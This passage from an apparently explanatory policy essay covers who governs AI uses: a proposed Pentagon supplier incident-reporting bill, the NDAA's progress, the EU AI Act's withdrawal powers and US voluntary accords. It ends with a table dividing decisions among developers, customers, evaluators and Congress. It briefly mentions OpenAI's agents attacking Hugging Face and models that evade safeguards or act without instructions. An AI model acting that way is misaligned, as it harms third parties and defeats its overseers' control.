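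Vincent explains that suppliers would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious weakness or worrying behaviour. They would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. OpenAI would probably have had to tell the Pentagon about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, if its contracts were large enough for the rules to apply.

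The bill would give the Pentagon some of the knowledge that developers say entitles them to decide which uses are allowed. It would not specify those uses, or require the Pentagon to stop using a model after a bad report. A duty to report also works only when the supplier can see the problem, and Anthropic could not see problems in a deployed copy of Claude Gov.

The House passed its version of the NDAA on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that it includes a programme to track AI incidents and weaknesses across the Pentagon. The committee version also had a framework to get new models into service faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July because of disagreements over military action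 against Iran and the size of the budget, not AI.

At the start of December, Congress still had no final text of the bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Republicans want to advance their priorities before they lose control. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending.

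Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. That improves the prospects of a stricter bill, but ending a Senate debate normally takes 60 votes, and Trump could veto the bill if it passed.

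The main weakness of leaving these decisions to a legislature is delay. The Pentagon demanded that suppliers allow all lawful uses, removed one supplier and signed up eight others while Congress was still working on its first general rules. Legislators can also avoid a hard choice by passing a vague phrase such as "appropriate levels", which leaves the Pentagon's lawyers to decide what it means.

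### Who can block a civilian release?

Governments have separate powers over whether a developer may release a model to the public. The European Commission's are among the most explicit. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to fix a violation or reduce a serious systemic risk. Under Article 93 it can also tell the developer to restrict the model's availability in the European Union, withdraw it or recall it.

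Under the Act, these measures are requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The Commission cannot make a developer offer a model in Europe. It could have a dangerous model withdrawn from the civilian market, but it has no authority over systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, so it could not decide whether an army may use the same model to choose targets.

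The United States has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company whose auditor found serious problems could release its model anyway, though its reputation would suffer somewhat.

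An executive order from earlier in 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. Officials can use this access to test a model, but a developer can decline to give it.

The US government can still act forcefully, as it did in June when it used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But export controls are a clumsy way to decide whether a model is safe for a US hospital to use.

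In September, senators discussed more direct powers. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the plan under discussion would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also considering a power to block the release of an unsafe model, though the company could challenge the block in federal court. Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI.

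According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill on advanced models, to require more incident reports and to override only weaker state laws. None of this had become law by the start of December.

All these measures are about stopping or delaying a release. None would settle whether a government can make a developer supply a model for a use the developer has refused. The closest power the US government has is the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use but never did.

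### Dividing the decision

No single body has both the knowledge and the authority to decide every question about a use. An independent laboratory can measure how often a weapon attacks the wrong vehicle, but it has no more right than Anthropic to say how many such attacks are acceptable. Congress has that right but cannot run the tests, so the laboratory can measure the error rate and Congress can set the limit.

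| Arrangement | Who has the final say | Dispute it would settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test report | The developer, on what it found | Whether the customer knew about a weakness when it bought the model | Whether the model works in the customer's setting |
| Customer's acceptance test | The customer | Whether this version is accurate enough, and refuses rarely enough, for the customer's work | Whether the customer set a fair standard |
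| Independent review | An evaluator whom neither side controls | Conflicting claims about test results, or about whether the customer kept to the contract | Whether anyone should use AI for the task at all |
| Statutory prohibition | The legislature, with courts to interpret it | Whether any supplier may provide a use | Uses that the law permits but a developer rejects |
| Exclusion in a contract, with notice of changes | The developer, for its own product | Whether this developer takes part | Whether a rival will |

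For drug doses, the first three arrangements would probably be enough. The developer would report that its model misses kidney disease, the hospital would test the model on its own prescriptions, and an independent laboratory would repeat part of the test if the two disagreed about the result.

A contract could prohibit using the system in fully autonomous weapons until a named evaluator with security clearance finds that the weapon meets a stated standard. The Pentagon would propose the standard, including limits on both wrong attacks and wrongful refusals, and would have to show it to the armed services committees, in secret if necessary. Neither the developer nor the officials who want the weapon would judge the result alone. The evaluator would need access to classified ranges and enough time and money to run thousands of trials. Few organisations have these today.

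Under this arrangement, Anthropic would have to give up the exclusion if Claude passed, and the military could then put Claude in a weapon. The Pentagon would have to wait until the evaluator had finished before using the model for this purpose.

The dispute over surveillance is one for Congress to settle, since testing can't. Congress would have to decide whether the government may use AI to combine purchased records about Americans and, if so, whether officials need a warrant. A statute could define "mass surveillance" by the number of people in a search, or by whether officials had a specific suspect, so that an analyst with 50,000 phone records would not have to guess whether a search counted. The statute would bind the Pentagon and every supplier. Until Congress acts, a developer's ban on this use is a weak substitute, but it gives the Pentagon a reason to explain why it wants the use.

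Some cases would be borderline under any wording. The parties could name a government lawyer outside the operational chain of command to decide them quickly and record the reasons so that an inspector could review them later. This would avoid the calls to Anthropic that Michael objected to.

A contract should also specify how long the developer must keep supplying the existing version after it adds a restriction or stops selling to the customer. About six months seems realistic, based on the Pentagon's plan for removing Claude. A commander would then know that no new restriction could take effect in the middle of an operation, and the developer could still refuse to supply the next model.
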